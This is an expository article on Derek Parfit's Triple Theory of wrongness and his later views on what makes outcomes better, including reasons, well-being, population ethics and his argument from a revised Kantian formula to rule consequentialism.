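# Derek Parfit's Triple Theory and His Later Account of What Makes Outcomes Good

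## What the Triple Theory says and what it is a theory of

The Triple Theory is an account of which acts are morally wrong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) presented it in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011). According to the theory, which Chappell sets out in *Parfit’s Ethics* (2021), an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a principle that meets three conditions. In Parfit's terms, the principle must be "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". These three conditions come from rule consequentialism, Immanuel Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, respectively. Philosophers have traditionally viewed these schools as rivals, with different methods and verdicts about which acts are right, as McNaughton and Rawling note in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles* (2014).

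The Triple Theory is about which acts are wrong, though it is easily mistaken for a theory of the good with three parts. The goodness of outcomes enters Parfit's statement of the theory only through the word "optimific", which describes a principle whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Someone could accept the theory and still have no settled view about which outcomes are better than others.

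### The three conditions

In the Triple Theory, a principle is a general rule about what people must do, may do or must not do, such as a rule against breaking promises for small gains. Parfit also used the word for the foundational claim by which he picked out such rules. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, keeps the two apart by calling the items picked out "rules". He stresses that Parfit's Kantian test, like the rule consequentialist one, applies to rules and only indirectly to acts. Whether a particular lie is wrong therefore depends on whether a rule that passes the tests forbids lies of that sort, not on whether that lie would make things go best.

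The optimific condition belongs to rule consequentialism. An act consequentialist holds that the right act is whichever available act would have the best results, and so may have to approve of killing an innocent person where that would save several others. A rule consequentialist asks which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and judges acts by those rules, which probably include one against killing the innocent. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, explains why the two views differ, drawing largely on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If everyone believed it right to do whatever would make things go best, things would probably not go best. People can also accept a rule without always obeying it. Hooker points out that complicated or very demanding rules are harder to teach, and that past a certain point the burden of teaching them outweighs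 the improvement in behaviour.

Parfit used "best" in what he called the impartial-reason-implying sense, in which the best outcome is the one that everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. This need not be the outcome with the greatest sum of happiness. Someone who thinks we all have reason to want benefits to go to the worst off can count a fairer outcome as better. Parfit believed that his argument from Kant would support principles of distribution that utilitarians reject.

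The willability condition comes from Kant's Formula of Universal Law, on which it is wrong to act on a maxim (roughly, a personal policy) that could not be a universal law, or that one could not will to be one. In *Responses*, his 2017 replies to critics, Parfit explains two changes he made to this formula. He dropped the appeal to maxims because a person can follow a bad policy without acting wrongly. An egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward, for example, does nothing wrong. He also asked what all of us could rationally will, whereas Kant had asked what each of us could. The result is the Kantian Contractualist Formula, on which each person ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will all people to accept. To apply it, each person imagines that she knows the relevant facts and can choose which principles everyone will accept. She could rationally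 will a set of principles if she would have sufficient reasons to choose it, meaning reasons strong enough to make the choice rational even if another choice would be rational too. "Uniquely" adds that no other principles meet this condition.

The idea of reasonable rejection comes from Scanlon, who proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if and only if it violates some principle that no one could reasonably reject. People typically object to a principle because of the burdens its acceptance would impose on them, and whether an objection is reasonable depends on how strong it is compared with the objections others would have to the alternatives. "Reasonable" is a moral word here, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists of Scanlon's kind do not expect to demonstrate reasonableness from outside the moral point of view. Parfit revised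 Scanlon's condition too, mainly by widening the grounds on which people may object.

A case from Parfit's 2002 Tanner Lectures, which he devised for another Kantian principle, can show how the conditions work together. You and a stranger, Black, lie in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. One possible principle requires rescuers to put a life before a limb.

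- Its acceptance would make things go better than the acceptance of the opposite principle, since dying is much worse than losing a leg.
- You could rationally will it, because you have sufficient reason to treat Black's well-being as mattering as much as yours. You could also rationally prefer to keep the leg. But Black, if she is young and can expect a good life, could not rationally will the opposite principle, so the opposite principle fails.
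- You could not reasonably reject it, given how much smaller your burden is than hers.

Saving the leg would therefore be wrong.

Parfit thought that the particular facts that make an act wrong, such as what a murderer does to his victim, matter more than the fact that a principle forbids it. In a passage that Chappell quotes, he describes his Kantian formula as picking out a "higher-level wrong-making property" that encompasses these more particular facts. He did not offer such formulas as definitions. In *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, published after his death, he argued that if "wrong" simply meant "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula would be a concealed tautology that anyone could accept, whatever their moral beliefs. To have substance, the claim must be that being disallowed in this way makes an act wrong in other senses: the act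 is unjustifiable to others, it is blameworthy, and it gives the agent reason to feel remorse and everyone else reason to feel indignation.

### Lives, numbers and Theory X

Parfit's definition of "best" does not by itself rank outcomes, and ranking them requires some further terms. A person's level of well-being is how well her life goes for her, whether that depends on pleasure, fulfilled desires or goods that matter regardless of what she wants. A life is worth living if it is, on the whole, good for the person who lives it. Some lives only just meet that standard, and a life of unbearable suffering with little good in it falls below it. Parfit often wrote of "quality of life". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, take this term to be deliberately broader than well-being, covering whatever makes a life worth living.

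Aggregation means adding together the benefits and burdens of different people. Suppose that doctors can give one patient twenty more years of life, or give each of a thousand others five more. If the doctors aggregate, they will compare twenty years with a total of five thousand, but if they refuse to, they will compare twenty years with the five that each of the others would gain.

Ranking outcomes becomes much harder when a choice affects who will exist and how many people there will be. The Non-Identity Problem is how to explain what is wrong with a choice that gives future people worse lives when those people would never have existed without it. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any large population with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being has to accept it. For example,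 ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion, which slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 would exceed.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used the name "Theory X" for a theory he hoped someone would find. It would have to solve the Non-Identity Problem and the Mere Addition Paradox, and avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and what he called the Absurd Conclusion. In the Mere Addition Paradox, steps that each look harmless, beginning with the addition of extra people whose lives are worth living, lead towards the Repugnant Conclusion. The Absurd Conclusion follows if good lives add less and less value as the number of people alive at one time grows, while bad lives keep all their disvalue. An enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and nearly everyone else flourishes would then be very bad if everyone lived in a single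 century, but very good if the same number of people, with the same quality of life, were spread over ten billion centuries. Several philosophers, including Gustaf Arrhenius, have since tried to prove that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements.

### From *Reasons and Persons* to the last papers

Parfit published slowly. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, recounts that Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons* after All Souls warned him that he would lose his place there if he did not publish a substantial book by 1984. Consequentialism is the only moral theory that features prominently in the book, and Scanlon is mentioned twice.

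By the mid-1990s Parfit was writing replies to a collection of critical essays that Dancy was editing. The replies grew until he withdrew them to make a separate book. In 1996 he offered Oxford University Press five books. He planned to call one of them *On What Matters*, a title he later gave to a rather different work. The planned book was to discuss the goodness of outcomes and the rightness of acts, focusing on distributive justice and future generations.

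That work began with Parfit's Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in November 2002. He argued there that a revised version of Kant's formula leads to rule consequentialism, which joined two parts of the later theory, and he left Scanlon's version of contractualism as "a subject for another day". A draft of the book went online in 2006 as *Climbing the Mountain*, named for his image of Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists climbing the same mountain on different sides. Many people who had seen advance drafts claimed to be disappointed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Climbing the Mountain* (2006), a blog post from that August.

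The first two volumes of *On What Matters* came out in 2011 and run to 1,440 pages. Mark Schroeder, reviewing them for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, counted four books in them: a monograph on reasons and rationality, a monograph based on the Tanner Lectures, a set of critics' essays with Parfit's replies, and an immense treatise on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. The Triple Theory comes from the second of these. Schroeder presents it as the common ground between the best versions of three theories, which agree about what actions are wrong but not necessarily about why.

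The third volume of *On What Matters* was published within weeks of Parfit's death in January 2017. He admitted in it that, in a book with this title, he had "said so little about what matters", and he hoped to say more in a fourth. Beard and Kaczmarek looked for that fourth volume among his drafts and letters but found no version of it. He did finish two papers on the subject. "Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?" appeared in *Theoria* in 2016, and "Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles" appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2017, after his death. Beard and Kaczmarek believe that these papers, read with his other writings, contain all the parts of a Theory X, although Parfit never said so. The paper on Scanlon, from a talk that Parfit gave in Bern in 2016, was published in 2021 under a title that Scanlon supplied. It bears on both sides of Parfit's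 work, since he proposes in it that people should be able to reject a principle because its acceptance would make things go much worse for future generations.

### How far Parfit was committed to the theory

Parfit ended the Tanner Lectures by remarking that he had not claimed that we should become rule consequentialists. His aim had partly been to revise the view that Kantian and contractualist theories are the main systematic rivals to consequentialism. In 2017 he replied to the philosopher Simon Kirchin, who had complained that Parfit was jettisoning familiar parts of all three traditions. Parfit compared this to jettisoning a ship's cargo to save the passengers and crew. Kirchin had also written that the Triple Theory in its present form "does not work". Parfit again limited his claim, answering that he had said only that there are strong reasons to accept the theory: "I did not claim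 that we ought to." He added that we could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted too often with our intuitions.

Parfit reconciled the concession about intuitions with his rule for applying his formulas by separating two stages. While a person works out which principles everyone could rationally will, she must set aside her beliefs about which acts are wrong, because the formula should help her reach those beliefs. She may appeal to them afterwards, when she decides whether to accept the formula. Hooker connects this with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, which Parfit endorsed in all three volumes. If a principle that passed every test permitted something monstrous, that would be evidence against the theory. Without a ranking of outcomes, it is hard to estimate how often this would happen,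 since a principle that is optimific on one ranking may not be on another.

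## What makes one outcome better than another

Parfit's impartial-reason-implying sense of "best" extends to "better", so one outcome is better than another when everyone would have more reason, from an impartial point of view, to want it. Parfit specified in the Tanner Lectures that these reasons come from features of the outcome itself. Suikkanen explains in the *Introduction* (2009) to a collection of essays on a draft of *On What Matters* that the impartial point of view is roughly that of an uninvolved spectator. Suppose someone reads about two ways an epidemic might go in a country where she knows nobody. If the facts give her, and everyone else, more reason to hope for the milder course, that course is better. Several outcomes can all be best, because Parfit often used "best" to mean "not worse than any alternative", as he explained in his 2017 replies.

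The definition does not appeal to right and wrong. If "best" meant "what it would be right to produce", the claim that right acts produce the best outcomes would be empty, because nobody could deny it. The optimific condition would also be circular, since a person would have to know which acts are wrong before she could tell which principles would make things go best.

Parfit thought that several great philosophers had overlooked this sense of "good" and "bad", and he used pain as his example. David Hume used "evil" to mean pain, so for him "pain is bad" meant only that pain is pain. Kant held that good and evil apply strictly to actions, and he agreed with a Stoic who cried out, in agony from gout, that he would never admit that pain was evil. The British philosopher David Ross thought that a bad outcome is one we have a duty to prevent, other things being equal. Since he also thought that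 we have no duty to prevent our own pain, he concluded that each person's pain is bad only for other people. On Parfit's account, pain is bad for the sufferer because she has reason to want not to be in pain. It is also impersonally bad, because everyone has reason to prevent or relieve it. An outcome in which more people suffer can be impersonally worse even if it is not worse for any of those people.

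### Where the reasons come from

All this assumes that there are things everyone has reason to want, whatever they care about. Many philosophers and most economists would deny this. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit sorts theories of practical reasons into two families. According to desire-based theories, our reasons for acting all come from our desires or aims. In the simplest version, a person has a reason to do something if it might help fulfil a desire she has now. In another, she has a reason if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. According to value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving, and Parfit held that desires provide no reasons at all.

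The two families of theories agree about most everyday choices, since people mostly want things that are in some way worth having. A desire can also affect how much a person enjoys or suffers from an outcome. If a woman longs to hear a concert, going will give her pleasure and missing it will distress her. On a value-based theory, her reason to go comes from that pleasure and from avoiding that distress.

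Desire-based and value-based theories disagree about a person who does not care about her own future agony. Suppose she knows she will be in agony next month unless she takes a pill today. She understands exactly what the agony will be like, has thought it over clearly, and still has no wish to avoid it. Taking the pill would fulfil none of her present desires, and further deliberation would not move her to take it. A desire-based theory then implies that she has no reason to take the pill. A value-based theory implies that she has a strong reason to want to avoid the agony, and hence to take the pill, because of what the agony would be like.

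Desire-based theorists might reply by requiring a person's desires to fit together without arbitrary distinctions. This would rule out the preference of a character in *Reasons and Persons* who would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, because he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. But as Chappell points out, he could become consistent by ceasing to care about agony on any day, which would make his mistake worse. Desire-based theorists might instead stipulate that every fully rational person desires to avoid agony. According to Suikkanen, Parfit answers that this assumes the reasons that rationality was supposed to explain. Michael Smith, a contributor to the same collection, was less sure that requirements on what to want can be cleanly separated from purely procedural ones. Some of the former might follow from the latter, in which case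 a desire-based theory could reach Parfit's conclusions from fewer assumptions.

Chappell discusses a different repair by David Sobel, who proposed that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. On this principle, the woman has a reason to take the pill today because she will want the agony to stop once it begins. Chappell replies that this gives her a reason to act but no reason to want to avoid the agony. The principle also treats the desire to avoid agony the same as an equally strong desire to suffer it, or to count blades of grass. The gap is serious for Parfit's account of good outcomes because he defines "best" by what people have reason to want. A desire-based theory could accept Sobel's principle and still give him no way to rank outcomes.

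### Two points of view

The pill case concerns only a person's own agony. To rank outcomes impartially, Parfit also needed reasons to care about strangers, and a value-based theory need not include any. He classified rational egoism, the view that each of us has most reason to do whatever would make our own life go best, as a value-based theory, but he thought it too narrow.

Parfit's argument against egoism in *Reasons and Persons* concerns how the egoist treats time. The egoist holds that it is irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much greater one later, because a pain feels just as bad whenever it comes. Chappell explains that this defence of prudence should worry an egoist, because a pain also feels just as bad whoever has it. Someone who refuses to sacrifice himself for others can hardly dismiss his present self's complaint at having to make sacrifices for his future self. The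 egoist could give up prudence and move towards a desire-based theory, but the agony argument is meant to rule out that move. In a simpler case, Parfit chooses a painful death to save several other people, although the rest of his life would have been well worth living and he would have felt no remorse had he refused. It is hard to see how that choice could be irrational.

The "wide" in Parfit's wide value-based objective view marks this departure from egoism. Everyone's well-being matters equally from the impartial point of view, but from her own point of view each person has some reason to care about everyone and stronger reasons to care about herself and those she loves. When the two points of view favour different choices, she often has sufficient reasons to choose either. Parfit believed that any of us could rationally give up our life to save two strangers, but he did not think reason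 requires this. He rejected the view of some moral theorists that it would be irrational to save oneself instead, because he thought it gives too little weight to the fact that each of us has only one life.

Henry Sidgwick believed that self-interested and impartial reasons have no common scale, so neither kind can ever outweigh the other. This view is now known as the dualism of practical reason. It implies that when the two kinds conflict, reason cannot settle which to follow, and Sidgwick called this "the profoundest problem in ethics". On his view, a man who let a million strangers die to spare himself a minute's discomfort would not be acting irrationally. In *Conflicting Reasons* (2016), Parfit claims that there are truths about the relative strength of the two kinds of reason, though only imprecise ones. He holds that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested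 reasons, but concedes that self-interest often gives a person sufficient reasons to choose the worse outcome, and sometimes even to act wrongly.

Smith doubted that Parfit was justified in comparing personal and impartial reasons so extensively, and argues in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason* that a value-based view of reasons strongly supports a dualism like Sidgwick's. According to Suikkanen, part of the worry is that Parfit matched different kinds of reason with different kinds of value but offered no general notion of goodness to cover them all. Parfit replied that each of us can weigh impartial reasons against our own from our actual, personal perspective. Cases like the man and the million strangers suggest that we can, at least at the extremes, even if nobody has explained how. Outcomes could still be ranked under a complete dualism, since the ranking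 uses only impartial reasons. The Kantian part of the Triple Theory is more vulnerable, because it depends on whether people with a great deal to lose could still rationally choose what is impartially best.

### What can count in an outcome's favour

Parfit used "outcome" broadly. As Suikkanen notes, one outcome of an act is that someone has done it, so facts about the act itself can be reasons to want or not to want the outcome that includes it. A world in which a man betrays his friend may be worse because of both the betrayal and the misery that follows. It is harder to say whether the ranking of outcomes can also include respect for moral constraints.

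Parfit gives a case in which the ranking of outcomes may differ from the ranking of acts. A poor woman finds a wallet full of banknotes and hands it to us. Things would go best if she kept it, but we may believe that the rich owner's claim gives us a stronger reason to try to return it. If so, we could have the strongest impartial reasons both to look for the owner and to hope that we fail to find him, so that we could permissibly give the wallet back to her.

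Well-being is the most obvious thing that makes outcomes better, but its distribution can matter too. The political philosopher John Rawls held that distribution belongs to the theory of what is right, so anyone who counts it as part of the good is no longer a consequentialist. Parfit disagreed, because on his definition a fairer outcome can be better even if the total benefits are smaller. But he did not think that the worst off should always come first. In one of his medical cases, either Green lives to twenty-five and a thousand others live to eighty, or Green lives one more year and the others die at thirty. Parfit thought it would plainly be wrong to give Green the extra year, since the others would together lose fifty thousand years of life.

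Another consideration is the quality of the best things in life, which became central to Parfit's last work on population. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) distinguishes this quality from the amount of well-being each person has. A composer who dies young may have had better things in her life than a neighbour who lives contentedly to ninety, even if her life went less well, and it may have gone less well only because she had those things for so few years. People can care greatly about such quality without being elitists, who care most about the well-being of the best-off people. Differences in quality can also make comparisons between outcomes imprecise.

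### Three theories of well-being

None of this settles what well-being is, a question Parfit took up in "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", a ten-page appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. The appendix divides theories of well-being into three kinds. Heathwood writes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020) that this division has since become orthodox. The theories are about what is good for a person in itself, unlike clean water, which is good only for what it leads to.

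**Hedonism** is the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad. Narrow hedonism treats pleasure and pain as distinctive kinds of feeling. Parfit objected that satisfying an intense thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no such feeling in common. He proposed instead that a pain is an experience the person wants to stop, and that it is worse the more she wants this. In support, he cited people who say, after taking certain drugs, that their sensations have not changed but that they no longer dislike them, and he noted that we would regard those drugs as effective painkillers.

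On **desire-fulfilment theories**, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. If every desire counts, some odd things count as benefits. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger does. It is hard to believe that this made Parfit's own life go better, so he considered a restricted version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood finds this too strict. A devoted fan's desire for her team to win is not about her own life, yet the victory seems to benefit her.

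According to **objective list theories**, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Chappell's candidates include happiness, achievement, friendship and helping others in need.

Parfit ended the appendix by suggesting a hybrid theory. Perhaps pleasure in worthless things has no value, and perhaps knowledge or love has no value for a person who takes no pleasure in it. What is good for someone would then be to be engaged in something worthwhile while strongly wanting to be. He never committed to any of these theories, though Heathwood suspects that he found the hybrid most attractive. The choice of theory can affect how we rank outcomes. A hedonist might rate a world of placid, contented people without knowledge or deep attachments very highly, while someone with a long list of goods might rate it rather low.

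These three theories are rival accounts of what is good for a person. They are unrelated to the three conditions on moral principles that the Triple Theory combines. A desire-fulfilment theory of well-being is also different from a desire-based theory of reasons. Someone could think that a stranger's life goes well when she gets what she wants, and also that everyone has reason to care about this, whatever they themselves desire.

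### Whether "impersonally better" means anything

Some philosophers deny that outcomes can be better or worse except for particular people. They say they understand "better for Anna" but not "better" on its own. Parfit answered in the Tanner Lectures that anyone who has the concept of a reason can understand the claim that everyone has reason to want one outcome more than another. The sceptic may still deny that there are such outcomes, but the dispute is then about what reasons people have rather than what "better" means. Anyone who accepts a desire-based theory or rational egoism will have to side with the sceptic. Parfit thought it was enough to answer that we all have reasons to want fewer people to suffer or die young.

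By 2016 some people were using the same denial to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If no outcome is impersonally better than any other, then an enormous population with lives barely worth living cannot be better than a smaller one with very good lives. Parfit objected that, on this view, a world in which everyone's life was full of suffering would be no worse than one in which everyone had very good lives. He called this "another Repugnant Conclusion".

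A sceptic's view is easier to accept when the same people would live in both worlds, because the sceptic can say that the world of suffering would be worse for each of them. But if the two worlds would contain entirely different people, nobody in the world of suffering would have been better off in the other, since none of them would have existed there. The sceptic can still say that their lives are bad for them, but not that it would have been better if the other people had lived instead.

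## Principles that everyone could rationally will

Some people will lose a great deal whichever principles everyone accepts. The Kantian part of the Triple Theory requires that even the people who lose most under the optimific principles could rationally choose them, and Parfit thought they could. He arrived at this claim by correcting faults in Kant's Formula of Universal Law one at a time. These corrections explain why he came to ask what everyone could will, and why he asked this about principles.

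### Maxims that could not be universal laws

Kant held that it is wrong to act on a maxim that could not be a universal law, which Parfit called the Impossibility Formula in *On What Matters*. The claim needs interpreting, because almost any maxim could be a universal law in some sense. The philosopher Onora O'Neill suggested that it is wrong to act on a maxim if we could not all act on it successfully. Parfit answered in the Tanner Lectures that this reading would make it wrong to act on the maxim "Become a doctor", since we cannot all become doctors.

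Kant's argument about lying promises suggests a weaker test. He claimed that if everyone thought such promises permissible, nobody would believe them, so nobody could make one successfully. Under this test, a maxim fails only if nobody could act on it successfully once everyone accepted it or believed it to be permissible.

Most wrong acts pass that test. If everyone accepted the maxim "Kill others whenever that would benefit me", many killings would still succeed. Many lies would also succeed if everyone accepted a similar maxim about lying. Even self-interested people usually gain from telling the truth, so most of what they said would be true, and listeners could not always spot the lies. Thieves would still find badly guarded property to steal.

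The test also forbids some acts that are clearly right. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lie works because the police assume that civilians think it wrong to lie to them. If all Germans had thought such lies permissible, the police would have believed nobody, and the lie would have failed. Kant's objection to the lying promise relies on the same reasoning. The two lies differ in their purpose, which plays no part in the test.

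Parfit rejected some of the counterexamples that critics had offered. Some critics had pointed out that if everyone gave to the poor, there would soon be no poor people to give to, so the maxim "Give to the poor" would fail. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard replied that the maxim's aim is to end poverty, which would happen if everyone accepted it. Parfit thought this a good answer, but it does not help with the German civilian, or with someone who has no children so that she can devote herself to the future of humanity, since humanity would have no future if everyone did the same.

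### "What if everyone thought like you?"

The Formula of Universal Law tests maxims by what a person could rationally will, so applying it does not require showing that a maxim would defeat itself. Parfit distinguished two versions. On the Law of Nature Formula, it is wrong to act on a maxim unless we could rationally will that everyone accepts it and acts on it. On the Moral Belief Formula, it is wrong to act on a maxim unless we could rationally will that everyone believes such acts to be permissible. These versions correspond, respectively, to the everyday challenges "What if everyone did that?" and "What if everyone thought like you?"

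Someone who applies either version cannot use a practice's wrongness as a reason why she could not will it, since she is trying to find out whether the practice is wrong. In Parfit's reading of Kant, she also cannot assume that reason requires her to care about other people. She asks whether the imagined world would be bad for her.

The formula works well for many common wrongs. Suppose each of a thousand fishing crews takes slightly more than its sustainable share of the stock. Each crew gains, and its extra catch does no noticeable harm to any other crew. A crew that considers only the effects of its own fishing may see nothing wrong with it. But no crew could rationally will that all of them fish like this, because the stock would collapse and every crew would lose its livelihood. Parfit thought the formula handles such cases better than act utilitarianism or the Golden Rule, and that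 this counts strongly in its favour.

Kant's formula gives the wrong answer in other cases. The **mixed maxims objection** concerns maxims, or policies, that are sometimes wrong to act on and sometimes not. Kant accepted the maxim "Never lie", but he could not rationally have willed that nobody ever lies, even to a murderer looking for his victim. The formula therefore implies that Kant acted wrongly whenever he acted on this maxim by telling someone the truth. Parfit proposed that we consider what a person is intentionally doing, including the effects she intends or foresees, and ignore the policy behind it. On this view, Kant did nothing wrong in telling a neighbour the truth, even if he would also have told the truth to a murderer.

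*On What Matters* adds two objections that this remedy does not answer. The **rarity objection** concerns wrong acts that very few people ever have the chance to do. An heir who could poison his uncle in extraordinary circumstances may know that nobody will ever be able to do the same to him, so he loses nothing by willing that everyone in those circumstances act as he does. The **high-stakes objection** is that a person may gain so much from a wrong act that she would be better off even if others were allowed to do it too. A traveller dying of thirst survives if she steals a companion's last water. If everyone did this, someone might one day steal hers, but she would have lived until then.

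The impartiality objection, which Parfit developed in the Tanner Lectures, applies to far more people. A white hotel owner who turns away black guests in the age of segregation could rationally will that every owner does the same, since every owner around him already does. He could also will that everyone, including black people, believes this to be right. Men who treated women as inferior could have willed that all men did so, and slave owners could have willed that everyone approved of slavery. The rich can will that nobody gives anything to the poor, because the poor have nothing to give them.

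The Golden Rule deals with these cases more easily. The hotel owner would not will the exclusion of black guests if he supposed that he would be black. Under Kant's formula, he asks instead what would happen if everyone did this to others, and he may know that nobody will ever do it to him. Korsgaard had defended the formula as a guide to everyday temptations such as meanness and taking advantage of people. Parfit replied that these are wrongs the powerful commit against the weak, and that the formula often permits them.

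### From one person's will to everyone's

Three philosophers had read Kant in ways that would avoid the impartiality objection. Thomas Nagel suggested that we should imagine being in everyone else's position. John Rawls suggested choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether we are rich or poor, men or women. Scanlon suggested asking whether everyone could will our maxim. Parfit treated these readings as possible ways to revise Kant's formula, since he found no support for them in Kant, who stated the formula nearly twenty times without referring to what everyone could will.

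Nagel's proposal requires a great deal of imagination. It is also open to an objection that Rawls made to similar theories. If I imagine living everyone's life, I may start to treat one person's burden as if another person's benefit could make up for it, as it might if both were part of a single life.

Parfit said that Rawls's veil of ignorance secures impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy". It removes disagreements by removing the knowledge that causes them. It also prevents people from objecting to the burdens they will bear, since they do not know that they will bear them. If each person assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone, her most rational self-interested choice is the principle that maximizes average well-being. Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, so he stipulated that people behind the veil know nothing about the probabilities. Parfit replied, following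 Nagel, that people who assumed an equal chance would be just as impartial, and that Rawls had given no good reason to prefer his stipulation.

Under Scanlon's proposal, everyone keeps her knowledge. A black traveller, knowing who she is, could not rationally will that everyone believes segregation to be permissible, so the hotel owner's practice fails the test. Parfit made one further change by asking about principles that everyone accepts instead of acts that everyone performs. Kant did nothing wrong in having no children, but a test of acts would condemn him because we could not rationally will that nobody has any. The result of these changes is the Kantian Contractualist Formula.

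Under this formula, each person chooses principles for everyone in her own thought experiment, so no one can gain from a stronger bargaining position. If people instead had to reach an agreement, those with more resources would have less to fear from failing to reach one, and could hold out for principles that favoured them.

For the formula to be useful, there must usually be exactly one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose. Parfit's clearest example concerns goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, where the total benefit will be the same however people divide them. Everyone could rationally choose a principle of equal shares, even someone who might have got more under another principle. Nobody could rationally choose a principle that gives her less than an equal share. A woman might generously take a smaller share on one occasion to help a stranger, but a principle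 that gave women smaller shares would apply to all women, and she has no reason to want that. Any unequal division gives someone less than an equal share, so equal shares is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose. Act utilitarianism allows any division in this case, including one that leaves some people with nothing. The fixed total makes this an easy case, and Parfit left harder ones aside in the lectures.

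### The argument for rule consequentialism

The Tanner Lectures give the argument from this formula to rule consequentialism in four premises. *On What Matters* divides it more finely. As McNaughton and Rawling outline the later version, it goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever they would have sufficient reasons to choose.
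3. The optimific principles are the ones that everyone would have the strongest impartial reasons to choose.
4. Nobody's impartial reasons to choose them would be decisively outweighed by conflicting reasons.
5. So everyone would have sufficient reasons to choose the optimific principles.
6. There are no significantly different principles that everyone would have sufficient reasons to choose.
7. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

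The first premise is the formula itself, and the second holds because the formula assumes that people know all the relevant facts, including facts about their reasons. The third follows fairly directly from what Parfit meant by "best". If the acceptance of certain principles would make things go best, so would choosing that everyone accept them. Most of the dispute is about the fourth and sixth premises.

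Parfit's case Lifeboat can test the fourth premise. White is stranded on one rock and five people on another. The tide is rising, and a rescuer can reach only one rock in time. Suppose White must choose between two principles for everyone to accept. One tells rescuers to save the greater number, and the other tells them to save whoever is nearest, which in this case is White. If she chooses the first principle, she will die.

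Parfit thought White could rationally consent to the rescuers saving the five instead of her, just as he thought any of us could rationally die to save two strangers. Many people will doubt this, but his argument does not depend on it, because White is choosing a principle for everyone, now and in the future, that will apply to a vast number of other rescues. If there will be a million rescues like hers, and saving the greater number saves four more people each time, she must weigh her own life against four million others.

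To show how little this requires of White, Parfit described a "strongly self-regarding" view, on which each of us has sufficient reason to give any stranger's well-being at least one-millionth of the weight we give our own. Even at that minimum, four million lives would together count four times as much as hers. In Parfit's own example, if a woman called Blue chooses the optimific principles, she and the people she loves will die young, but several million others will not. He claimed only that Blue could rationally make this choice, though perhaps she could also rationally refuse.

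Parfit gave a more ordinary example of a choice on this scale. A hundred million rich people vote on whether each should pay a tax of ten thousand dollars to help the world's poorest people. Someone who casts the deciding vote in favour loses ten thousand dollars, and the poorest gain a trillion dollars. It is hard to believe that her vote would be irrational.

Rational egoists will reject the fourth premise, and so will people who think that all reasons come from desires. They must say that some people have no reason to care about the deaths of strangers. Sidgwick's dualism is no obstacle, because it implies that everyone always has sufficient reason to do what is impartially best. The more practical difficulty is that the argument depends on rival principles making things much worse, since White has much less to weigh against her life if the difference is slight. Parfit allowed for this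 by extending his conclusion to principles whose acceptance would be close to optimific.

The sixth premise depends on a difference between the people who lose under the two principles. White has a strong personal reason to reject the principle of saving the greater number, but she also has strong impartial reasons to choose it. Someone in a larger group, farther from the rescuers, will die if everyone accepts the principle of saving the nearest. She has a strong personal reason to reject that principle, and she also has impartial reasons to reject it, since many more people would die under it. She has no reason to choose it, so she could not rationally do so. The argument assumes that when a principle makes things much worse, it is much worse for particular people, who then have personal reasons to reject it.

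Some critics think the argument departs too far from Kant. Seiriol Morgan argues in *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* that Parfit misrepresents Kant's project, and that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism. McNaughton and Rawling point out that Parfit starts with reasons that exist independently of any rational procedure. They say that, for Kant, nothing outside the rational will could supply such reasons. They may well be right about Kant. If so, the argument could still be sound, but fewer Kantians would have to accept its first premise.

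### One's own child on the rock

It is harder to accept that a parent could rationally choose a principle under which her child would die. Suppose White is a child, and her mother must save either her or the five. Many people believe that the mother may save her daughter, and some believe that she must. If the optimific principle required the mother to save the five, she might seem to have decisive reasons to reject it.

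Parfit replied in *On What Matters* that the optimific principles would not require this. Parents would have to love their children much less to be ready to abandon them whenever they could save more strangers, and that would make things go worse. Hooker also expects the best rules to let people favour their friends and families, because stamping out such feelings would be too burdensome. McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the case for friendship rests on the burden of getting rid of it. Parfit's reply is less open to this objection, since it appeals to how much worse life would be with weaker love.

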